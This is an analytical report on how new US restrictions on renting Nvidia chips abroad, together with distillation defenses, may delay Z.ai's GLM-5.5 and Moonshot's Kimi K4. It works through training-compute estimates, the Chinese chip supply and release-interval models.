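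"Begun" is probably too strong for Google, because the September advisory already listed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models Moonshot had used. Moonshot more likely increased its use of Google's models. Meta may have been a new source, since the advisory listed none of Meta's models.

A lab can switch to another teacher, such as Gemini, whose traces worked well in the s1 experiment. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that some teachers' outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, and a lab has to use time and computing power to find that out. It may also have to write new prompts and filters for the new teacher. Moonshot's reported slowdown suggests that the substitutes did not fully replace what it had lost.

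The shift is therefore a success for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are now harder to copy, but only a partial success for the US government, which wants to protect American AI as a whole. If Google's best models are nearly as good as the ones the labs lost, the main benefit will be a delay while the labs adjust. Google could prolong that benefit by adopting similar defenses. Even then, the labs could use open-weight models, whose full reasoning anyone can read and whose developers can't cut anyone off. Those models would be weaker teachers, so the defenses would lower the quality of the available data without ending distillation.

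### Government and Congress

The US government has so far mostly encouraged companies to defend themselves. In its April 23 memo, the White House called for companies and the government to share more information, and for ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise distillation with other governments, in a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

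By mid-October, the executive branch had still not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List in response to the distillation accusations. White House adviser David Sacks suggested that companies' technical defenses could reduce the need for government intervention. This makes the claims of 90 to 99 percent more important, because officials may treat them as a reason to wait.

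OpenAI supports a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign groups that extract American models' abilities. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would do something similar, and the House committee vote on it was unanimous, according to CNAS (2026). CNAS, a Washington think tank, judged in June that existing defenses were insufficient. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, agrees that the threat is serious but wants lawmakers to avoid harming the wider AI industry.

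Two other proposals target the finished Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from buying or using the models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defense bill would have the Defense Department ban models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai. The ban would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation, so an American product built on Moonshot's Kimi, such as Cursor's Composer 2, could lose military customers.

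Both proposals would make it harder to sell models distilled from American ones in the United States, but neither would make the distillation itself more difficult. Both were still pending in mid-October, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

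## Z.ai and the late GLM-5.5

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defenses while Z.ai was preparing its largest model yet. GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, would be four times as large as earlier models in its line. Z.ai has a data center full of Chinese chips, and several articles say it trains its models on Huawei hardware, so it is unclear how American chips could be delaying GLM-5.5.

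### Five releases from one base model

GLM-5, like most large models today, is a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain 256 small networks and send each token through only a few of them. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv, Hou et al., 2026), Z.ai's technical report, states that the model has 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active for each token. The older GLM-4.5 had 355 billion, with 32 billion active. Z.ai also increased the training data from 23 trillion tokens to 28.5 trillion. About 27 trillion of those tokens were used for general training, and most of the rest were used to train the model to handle texts of up to 200,000 tokens.

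| Model | Date in 2026 | Parameters | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | February 11 | 744 billion | New base model |
| GLM-5.1 | April | 744 billion | Stays productive longer on programming tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 744 billion | Handles texts of up to a million tokens |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 753 billion | More post-training |
| GLM-5.4 | November 23 | About 750 billion | Runs its middle layers twice |
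| GLM-5.5 | Planned for November | About 3 trillion | Not released |

All five released models seem to rest on the pretraining that Z.ai did for GLM-5. Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists the same total and active parameter counts for the first three, and the later models' small differences in size look like differences in how the parameters were counted. The company built GLM-5.4 from the GLM-5 base model. In its description of *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training. Those gains were large, including a rise from 4.6% to 28.3% on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests work through a computer's command line.

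Z.ai has thus kept improving for nine months without paying for another large pretraining run. But this approach depends heavily on good post-training data, and Z.ai used American models to prepare some of it. Zeng and colleagues write that Z.ai looked for reinforcement learning problems that its own GLM-4.7 rarely solved but that "stronger teacher models" such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could. Z.ai also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 test the websites that GLM-5 built in an internal benchmark.

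Choosing problems this way is milder than training on another model's reasoning traces, which the passage does not mention. It still requires many answers from American models, and OpenAI now forbids competitors from using its models this way. Losing that access would slow Z.ai's post-training even if the company never trained on reasoning traces.

GLM-5.5 is four times as large as the old model, so Z.ai can't make it through more post-training alone. It has to either pretrain a new model or expand the old one and train it much further, and both take far more chips than the releases since February did.

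### Running the middle layers twice

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which refines the numbers that represent the token. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice with the same parameters, and the last 24 run once. Each token therefore makes 26 + 2 × 28 + 24 = 106 passes through 78 layers, 36% more than if every layer ran once, and the parameters need no extra memory.

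Looped models trained from scratch have tended to perform worse than ordinary ones with the same training budget, so Z.ai converted its existing base model through continued training. At first, the second pass overwrote the results of the first. The model's internal values grew with each pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike those in their training. Z.ai fixed this with a gate that sets how much of a pass's result to keep for each token. The second pass reuses most of what the first stored about the preceding text, which limits the extra memory needed.

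The only controlled evidence for Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.4 matches models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters comes from a much smaller model, with 30 billion. Z.ai trained a looped and an ordinary version, using about 10% more computing power for the looped one, and Maier reports these scores:

| Test | Ordinary | Looped | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 19.17 | 30.42 | 11.25 |
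| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.58 | 56.26 | 8.68 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.33 | 47.67 | 7.34 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | 71.65 | 75.05 | 3.40 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20 | 53.47 | 3.27 |

The loop seems to help, since 10% more training alone would be unlikely to produce gains this large. But the experiment compares two models with the same number of parameters. To support its claim, Z.ai would have to compare a looped model with an ordinary one three or four times as large, and it has not published such a test at any size.

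There is also reason to doubt that the claim holds in general. Running layers again gives the model more computation per token but no more room to store facts. Z.ai itself argues that the loop suits tasks such as large software projects, which need more computation rather than more knowledge. The loop also adds only 36% to GLM-5's computation per token, whereas an ordinary 3-trillion-parameter model with four times as many active parameters as GLM-5 would add 300%.

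For the full-size model, Z.ai has published only a comparison with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.4 won 51.1% of the comparisons, lost 23.1% and tied the rest, but Z.ai did not say what the tasks were or who judged them. The model also tends to spend long stretches checking and correcting itself, which the company calls "marathon thinking". In early outside coding tests, it took about four times as long as a competitor at its highest effort setting.

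Anyone with enough hardware could test the claim properly if Z.ai released the weights. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes its plan to do so "after completing necessary safety hardening". Willison also notes that three days earlier Thinking Machines Lab had released another looped model, Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times.

For now, GLM-5.4 is best seen as a good way to get more out of an old base model. If Z.ai thought looping could replace parameters, it would have little reason to build GLM-5.5 at the size GLM-5.4 supposedly matches.

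### What 3 trillion parameters cost to train

A rough formula gives the arithmetic that pretraining requires:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

To predict each token, the model does about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula leaves out the inactive experts because they aren't used for that token. For GLM-5, the total is 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion, or 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

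The time this takes depends on the chips:

time = training operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilization)

Utilization is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% utilization it performs about 396 trillion.

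Z.ai has not published GLM-5.5's active parameter count or the size of its training data. Suppose that the active parameters grow fourfold, in line with the total, to 160 billion, and that the data stays the same. Training would then take 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. With 750 H100s, about the limit for renting without a US license, this works out as

2.7 × 10²⁵ ÷ (750 × 396 trillion) ≈ 92 million seconds,

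which is nearly three years. GLM-5 itself would take about nine months on the same chips.

The fourfold assumption may well be too high. Between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, Z.ai doubled total parameters but raised active parameters by only a quarter. Two more doublings on that pattern would give 3 trillion parameters, with 62.5 billion active. The table shows how much this and other assumptions matter. Each row changes only the assumptions listed in it, and the last column gives the number of H100s needed to finish in 90 days.

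| Assumption | Time on 750 H100s | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 160 billion active parameters, 28.5 trillion tokens, 40% utilization, 16-bit | 2.9 years | 8,900 |
| 62.5 billion active parameters | 1.1 years | 3,500 |
| Twice as many tokens | 5.8 years | 17,800 |
| 30% utilization | 3.9 years | 11,900 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 1.5 years | 4,400 |
| 62.5 billion active parameters and 8-bit arithmetic | 7 months | 1,700 |

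The last row assumes the full benefit of 8-bit arithmetic, which training rarely gets. Even so, it shows that 750 H100s might be enough for a model of this size if the model is sparse enough. But the table covers only the main training run. Experiments, failed attempts and post-training also need chips. If Z.ai loops GLM-5.5's layers too, any training with the loop in place will take about a third longer.

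Money is a smaller obstacle for Z.ai than getting a few thousand fast chips that can work together for months. The run in the first row takes 19 million GPU-hours, which would cost $38 million at the $2 per hour that DeepSeek assumed for its V3 model. Z.ai can afford that. In February, *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, put the proceeds of the company's stock market listing at $558 million.

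Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, so it could not have been counting on pretraining the model after the US rule took effect on November 19. It had probably done most of that work by then, on either Chinese or American chips.

### Where the Huawei claim comes from

Z.ai has had trouble buying American chips since the US added it to the Entity List in January 2025. A committee from several US government departments decides by majority vote which companies to add, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Z.ai said the decision to list it "lacks factual basis", in a statement published by Geopolitechs.

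Against that background, training a Chinese model without American chips would be an important achievement. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai said it trained the GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips with MindSpore, Huawei's software for training models, and used no Nvidia chips at any stage. The article does not specify where Z.ai said this.

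The Hugging Face article of February makes a similar claim, credits it to Reuters and adds that Z.ai has not confirmed it. But Reuters made a narrower claim on February 11, citing a company statement that Z.ai had developed GLM-5 "using domestically manufactured chips for inference", including Huawei's. Inference means running a finished model. A reader who overlooked the words "for inference" could easily have thought the sentence was about training. Caixin Global (2026) also describes Z.ai's work with Huawei and another chipmaker, Moore Threads, as adapting GLM-5 for inference.

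In January 2026, Z.ai announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, on Ascend chips, according to Invezz's *China’s Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026). Digital Applied points out that GLM-Image is smaller than GLM-5 and that Z.ai made no equivalent claim for GLM-5. The company had good reason to advertise such a claim if it were true, so its silence a month later is evidence against the story that GLM-5 was trained on Ascend chips.

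The technical report does too. Its chapter on Chinese chips covers seven makers but deals only with deployment, such as compressing GLM-5 to fit on a single Huawei machine. The passages on reinforcement learning contain several hints of Nvidia hardware:

- Z.ai tried several versions of one operation, including one written for CUDA, Nvidia's own programming platform.
- Its training engine used a function from PyTorch, a rival of MindSpore. PyTorch can also run on Huawei chips through an adapter, but this does not fit the claim about MindSpore.
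- GLM-5 generated its practice answers in an 8-bit floating-point format. The H100 supports that format directly and the Ascend 910B does not. The version of GLM-5 for Huawei machines uses 8-bit and 4-bit integers instead.

None of this proves that Z.ai pretrained GLM-5 on Nvidia chips, since a lab can use different hardware for different stages. But the figure of 100,000 chips is hard to believe. Even if each Ascend chip were only a fifth as fast as an H100, that many could pretrain GLM-5 in ten days, and GLM-5.5 in 40 days under the fourfold assumption, so a company with such a cluster would not be short of computing power.

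The claim that Z.ai trained the GLM-5 models entirely on Huawei chips is therefore unsupported, and for GLM-5 itself it is probably false.

### The data center with Chinese chips

The evidence for Z.ai's data center is better. In July 2026, people familiar with the matter said the company had built a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips to train and run its GLM models (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*). At full power, it would use about as much electricity as 750,000 households.

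The data center was running far below full power at the time. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Z.ai had switched on only part of the site. *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, says that the site held at least 10,000 chips and that Z.ai had several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Even at a generous 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 10,000 chips need only 20 megawatts, or 2% of the site's capacity.

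One such cluster might still be enough to pretrain GLM-5.5, though slowly. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Huawei's 910C, a newer chip than the 910B, has about 60% of an H100's performance when running models. Training is harder to make efficient on unfamiliar hardware. If each Chinese chip did only a third of an H100's useful work in training, a cluster of 10,000 would take about eight months for a model with 160 billion active parameters, or three months for one with 62.5 billion. Several clusters working together would be faster.

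But Z.ai also needs the chips to serve customers, and its business is growing quickly. 中财网 reports that its annual recurring revenue could reach $1 billion. In July, Z.ai bought XCore Sigma, whose software helps chips from different makers run AI models more efficiently and cheaply. The purchase makes the most sense if Z.ai runs its models on a mixture of Chinese chips, as the GLM-5 report describes.

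### Why a rule on American chips might still matter

Z.ai could still rent chips while on the Entity List, which restricts shipments but not remote access. The listing gave Z.ai a strong reason to rent by making chips so difficult to buy.

Z.ai may have been training GLM-5.5 partly on Nvidia chips rented abroad. This would explain why a person familiar with the company expected the new rule to delay the model, and it fits the hints in the GLM-5 report. But no public record shows how many chips Z.ai rents, or where.

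Another possibility is that Z.ai trains its models in China but runs them for some customers on rented chips. The US rule also covers running models, so if Z.ai lost the rented chips, it would have to move those customers to its Chinese chips, leaving fewer for training. The delay would then depend on how many foreign customers Z.ai was willing to turn away.

Competition for Chinese chips could have a similar effect. Constantin reports that Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and other labs that lose their rentals will presumably do the same, while Z.ai still has most of a data center to fill. The effect would probably take more than a few months to appear, since chipmakers have to complete existing orders first.

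Or the forecast may simply be wrong. It comes from one person, and a large model can be late for ordinary technical reasons.

The first explanation seems the most likely, though a delay of a few months fits better with trouble in post-training, when Z.ai has a pretrained model but needs many chips to finish it. The forecast was for a delay into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Z.ai had lost the chips it needed for most of its pretraining, it would probably have expected a much longer delay.

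Post-training should be easier to move than pretraining. In GLM-5's reinforcement learning, one group of chips generated practice attempts while another updated the model. Chinese chips can already run GLM models, so they could generate the attempts. Z.ai could instead spread that work over several small chip rentals.

Moving GLM-5.5 to a different make of chip in the middle of training is risky, however. GLM-5 uses an operation that picks which earlier tokens the model should attend to. Zeng and colleagues found that when versions of this operation did not give exactly the same result every time, performance collapsed after only a few steps of reinforcement learning. Different chips and software could introduce many small discrepancies of this kind, and Z.ai's engineers would have to find and fix the harmful ones before finishing GLM-5.5.

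## Moonshot and the forecast for Kimi K4

Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers providers outside China, so the new US rule threatens it more directly than it threatens Z.ai. Reuters' sources expected Moonshot to take twelve months or more between releases, up from six, if it lost all its computing power abroad. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027 instead of around January. Both dates depend on which of Moonshot's models count as major releases.

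### The release record

Moonshot has released Kimi models far more often than every six months. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of how well AI models can identify a text's author, gives exact release dates for most of them.

| Model | Release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | New base model |
| K2-0905 | September 4, 2025 | Update |
| K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | Pretraining on text and images together |
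| K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | Update |
| K3 | July 16, 2026 | New, much larger base model |
| K3.1 Pro | Early November 2026 | Follow-up to K3 |

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) also lists K2 Thinking and K2.7 Code, which brings the average to roughly one model every two months. The six-month interval comes from counting only K2, K2.5 and K3. K3 came out 170 days after K2.5, and the same gap would put K4 at the beginning of January 2027.

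There is a good case for counting K2.5, because it involved more than another round of post-training. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes joint pretraining on text and images, and a system that splits a complex task into parts for several agents to work on at once. But Moonshot measures K3's progress against K2, and K2.5 was not a jump in size like the one from K2 to K3.

If only new, larger base models count, the last interval, from K2 to K3, was already twelve months. At that pace, K4 would be due in July 2027 even without new restrictions, and the model due in January would be something like a K3.5. This interval may be the better precedent because K4 would be significantly larger than K3, according to a report by The Information cited in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

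The people who spoke to Reuters were evidently using the six-month count. If Moonshot releases nothing as substantial as K2.5 in early 2027, that would be better evidence that the restrictions had slowed it than a K4 release in mid-2027, which would not show this by itself.

### What Moonshot built

K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, of which 104.2 billion are active for each token. K2 had 1.04 trillion, with 32.6 billion active, according to a summary of the technical report *Kimi K3*. Each of K3's mixture-of-experts layers routes a token to 16 of 896 small networks, or less than 2%.

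Moonshot also changed how K3 handles long texts. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In three of every four layers, K3 instead uses Kimi Delta Attention, which updates a fixed-size record with each token, so the work grows only in proportion to the text's length. Because the record loses some detail, every fourth layer still compares each token with all earlier ones. Another change lets later layers directly use the results of much earlier ones.

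Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) estimates that these changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2, so Moonshot would need about 40% as much computing power as before to reach a given level of performance. This is the company's own estimate, but an improvement of roughly that size would help explain how a lab short of chips could train such a large model.

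For post-training, Moonshot first made nine specialized versions of the model, covering general tasks, agentic work and programming at three levels of reasoning effort each. It then distilled all nine into one model. Because Moonshot owned these teacher models, it had full access to their probabilities, which it could never have with Claude. This does not settle whether Moonshot also trained K3 on American models' outputs, as US officials allege.

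Reinforcement learning for agents also needs environments for the agents to work in. Moonshot created 51.2 million temporary virtual computers during training and testing, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. That suggests a large investment in post-training, and outsiders can't estimate the computing power used for post-training from the model's size.

### The chips behind K3

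InfoQ (2025) reports that Moonshot trained K2 on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Moonshot's announcement of K3 does not name the training chips. It mentions testing code on Nvidia H200s and another maker's processors, but such testing takes only a few chips.

On July 22, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Buying the servers would have broken US export rules, but using chips in Thailand remotely was generally legal at the time, according to Wiley.

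In November, Bloomberg reported on documents that show Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China (relayed by Stan, 2026, in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight GPUs each, the servers would hold 256 GPUs with the computing power of about 640 H100s. A cluster of that size would be useful for experiments or for running K3, but small for training a model of K3's size.

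The Information's account that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to K3 is plausible because it fits both Kratsios' claim about Thailand and Moonshot's later behavior. But none of these reports shows what share of the training took place abroad, and the forecast for K4 depends heavily on that share.

### Too few chips for its customers

Three days after releasing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. The company said demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached its GPU capacity. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot planned to admit new ones in batches, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

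A sudden rush of customers can overwhelm any company, so the pause alone is weak evidence of a lasting shortage. But many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) lists its output speed as 32.9 tokens, or about 25 words, per second. K3's high price is weaker evidence of a shortage than its speed. It cost 3.4 times as much per output token as GLM-5.2, but it also has 2.6 times as many active parameters, so most of the difference could reflect the cost of running it.

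K3 is hard to serve because of its size. At four bits per parameter, the format Moonshot uses for most of the model, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the 0.64 terabytes of GPU memory in a server with eight H100s. Moonshot recommends running K3 on groups of at least 64 closely connected chips, so an efficient installation needs as many GPUs as eight of those servers.

Serving customers and training models also compete for the same chips. Each GPU that Moonshot uses to answer Kimi users' questions is one fewer for training K4, unless it is too old or too isolated to be useful for training. Publishing K3's weights helps relieve this pressure because other companies, including American ones that can easily buy Nvidia chips, can run the model themselves. Moonshot loses some revenue to them but keeps more of its computing power for research.

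### Why renting abroad leaves Moonshot exposed

Moonshot rents its servers from data center operators, so it could lose them when export rules change, even if it has done nothing wrong and is willing to pay more. An operator that breaks the US rule risks losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips, and a single Chinese customer is rarely worth that risk. A company that owns its chips can keep using them, at least until they wear out or become too slow.

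Moonshot's preference for overseas providers adds to the problem. These providers could offer Blackwell chips that US rules bar Chinese companies from buying, which was an advantage while remote access was legal. Z.ai and Alibaba also rented abroad, but Z.ai has its partly finished data center and Alibaba has a large cloud business in China.

The Indonesian deal gives an idea of how much Moonshot stood to lose. The company scrapped the $150 million agreement for access to Blackwell chips after the US announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At $3.40 per GPU-hour, roughly what Alibaba seems to have paid for GB300s, $150 million would buy 44 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 5,000 GPUs for one year or 2,500 for two. Even 2,500 of these GPUs have the computing power of more than 6,000 H100s, about eight times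 what the rule allows without a license.

*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 used the same number, the formula applied earlier to GLM-5.5 gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for its training run. At 40% utilization, that would take about 2.7 million GPU-hours on GB300s, or 6% of what the deal might have provided. A model with twice the active parameters and twice the data would need about a quarter of what the deal might have provided. The price and the amount of training data are assumptions, but the deal was probably large enough for K4's final pretraining run, with plenty of computing time left for experiments and post-training.

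By contrast, 750 H100s would take just over a year to repeat the K3 run on K2's data. A larger K4 would take longer, so small rentals can't replace a deal like the Indonesian one for pretraining.

### The search in Europe and China

Moonshot was looking to rent chips in Europe before BIS published its rule. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described the search on November 6, when US law did not yet restrict such rentals. CNBC also reported on the search before November 26, when Reuters wrote that Moonshot was stepping up its efforts. So the company already wanted more capacity, and the rule made an existing shortage worse.

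According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot was mainly interested in running finished models but also asked about training clusters. The rule's license-free limit of about 330 B200s is enough for five groups of 64 chips, so Moonshot could serve K3 from several small, unconnected European sites and use more of its remaining large clusters for training. Renting a European cluster to train K4, however, would almost certainly require a license, which BIS has little reason to grant.

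Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, which could help pay for the hardware. Moving to different chips means rewriting kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations efficiently on a particular processor. K3 could shorten the move, since Moonshot says an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel work late in its development. But one of Reuters' sources thought that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall.

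### What it would take to double the interval

A simple model shows how large a loss the forecast requires. Suppose part of the six months goes to work that does not need large clusters, such as designing the architecture, preparing data and running small experiments. The rest goes to work whose speed depends on the number of chips. If r is the share of the first kind of work and f is the share of computing capacity that Moonshot loses, then

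interval = 6 × [r + (1 − r) ÷ (1 − f)] months

The research takes as long as before, while the other work slows down. With half the chips, for example, it takes twice as long. Setting the interval to twelve months gives

f = 1 ÷ (2 − r)

If research takes up half the interval, Moonshot would have to lose two-thirds of its capacity. With no such research, it would have to lose half. The table gives the interval in months for other combinations.

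| Capacity lost | Research is 25% of the interval | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 67% | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| 80% | 24 | 18 | 12 |

The true research share is unknown but probably substantial. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) attributes K3 to months of work on architecture and training methods, some of which Yang Zhilin presented at an Nvidia conference in March. Such work often starts with small models. InfoQ reports that while developing K2's training method, Moonshot ran an experiment on a 53-billion-parameter model, about a twentieth of K2's size. Moonshot could still run experiments like that on a few hundred rented GPUs.

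Losing all overseas access would therefore double the interval to twelve months if roughly half to four-fifths of Moonshot's capacity were abroad. That share seems reasonable for a company that prefers foreign providers. If the share were much higher, twelve months would look optimistic. For example, if Moonshot lost 90% of its chips and research took up half the original interval, the next model would take 33 months. So the forecast seems to assume either that Moonshot has considerable capacity in China or that it would replace some of what it lost.

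The model leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **Growth.** The formula assumes that K4 needs no more computing power than K3. If it needs twice as much and research is half the interval, losing a third of capacity is enough for a twelve-month wait. If it needs three times as much, the interval doubles even if Moonshot loses nothing. K3 had about three times as many active parameters as K2, so an increase of that size is realistic.
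- **Customers.** Suppose half of Moonshot's chips serve users. If it protects them and takes the whole loss out of training, losing a third of all its chips removes two-thirds of its training capacity. If it turns users away instead, training may hardly suffer.
- **Efficiency.** Another improvement of 2.5 times would make up for a 60% loss of chips. But Moonshot was presumably counting on some improvement anyway, and would normally use it to build a better model.

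Growth in computing capacity matters most for K4's timing, because losing a planned expansion can delay the model even if Moonshot keeps every chip it already has. The scrapped Indonesian deal is therefore better evidence for a delay than the fact that Moonshot rents chips abroad.

### The condition in the forecast

Under the rule, Moonshot can keep some of its overseas computing power. Rentals below the threshold remain legal, and data centers that were already serving Moonshot on a large scale have until about February 17, 2027, to get a license.

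To release K4 in January as planned, Moonshot would have to finish most of the training before the February cutoff, while it could still legally use its existing rentals. If K4 misses January, the loss of new capacity is a more likely cause than the cutoff, unless rental providers end their contracts early.

A partial loss of capacity would delay K4 less. If Moonshot lost between a quarter and half of its capacity and K4 needed no more computing power than K3, the table implies a release between about February and the start of June 2027. A much larger K4 could take longer. Forecasts of Moonshot's progress have also been too pessimistic before. *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model as close to the American leaders as K3 for at least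 another six months.

A total loss could still happen, even though the rule does not require it, if more sellers of Nvidia chips refuse to supply data centers that have any Chinese customers.

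## What could replace the lost computing power

Data centers abroad supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The paper also reports that, before the new US rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this overseas capacity to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies have the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s at home, and the growth they could lose abroad is larger than the capacity they rent there now.

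The table gives rough estimates of what could take its place, in H100 equivalents.

| Substitute | Possible amount | Timing | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | 150,000 to 480,000 a year | In production, but with long waits | Advanced factories and memory |
| Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong | Up to 600,000 | Months, if Beijing lets them in | Beijing's approval |
| Weaker Nvidia graphics cards | Under 100,000 | Unclear | Nvidia's supply |
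| Small rentals abroad | About 760 per data center | Now | Cautious sellers and operators |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 70,000 to 480,000 so far | Partly in use already | Price and enforcement |

### How Chinese chips compare with Nvidia's

Huawei's Ascend chips are the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. A large model runs on many chips at once, so besides processing speed, each chip needs enough memory to hold its share of the model, enough bandwidth to move data between that memory and the processor, and fast links to the other chips.

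The table shows the makers' own figures, with speeds in petaflops. Huawei announced the 950 chips in September 2025. It planned to release the 950PR in early 2026 and the 950DT, designed partly for training, at the end of that year.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 | Not supported | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s |
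| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Not given | 1 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Not given | 1 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 2 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

The 910C's rated 16-bit speed is 80% of an H200's or H100's, but it runs models at only about 60% of an H100's speed. At that speed, Moonshot would need about 10,000 of them to replace the 2,500 GB300s that its Indonesian deal might have provided for two years.

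The 950DT has only a fifth of the GB300's 8-bit speed, but its links to other chips are slightly faster, which suits Huawei's strategy of connecting many weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 910Cs to reach about 300 petaflops, compared with 180 for the 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei system used about four times as much electricity as a comparable Nvidia rack. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than most countries can. Most of Z.ai's one-gigawatt site was still unused in July, which suggests that chips are scarcer than power.

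The gap between American and Huawei chips is likely to grow. Tom's Hardware cites a Council on Foreign Relations projection that the best American chips could be more than 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. Chinese companies can't legally import those American chips, so the gap matters more for their competition with American labs than for replacing the computing power they rented.

### How many chips China can make

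Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips. Dies are the pieces of silicon inside a chip, and a 910C contains two. At 60% of an H100 each, 600,000 910Cs would equal 360,000 H100s. If Huawei turned all 1.6 million dies into chips like the 910C, they would equal 480,000 H100s. Actual output may have been quite different from these plans.

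A shortage of memory could keep output well below these figures. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Two South Korean companies and an American one make nearly all of it, and the US restricted its sale to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, could produce about two million stacks in 2026. Each 910C uses eight, so that would be enough for 250,000 chips, with the combined computing power of 150,000 H100s. Huawei could add to that total by using foreign memory it had stockpiled.

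Huawei also depends on SMIC, China's top chipmaker, to produce its processors. SMIC can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns in a single step, so it has to build up these patterns in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the bank Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was already running at 98% of capacity, and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

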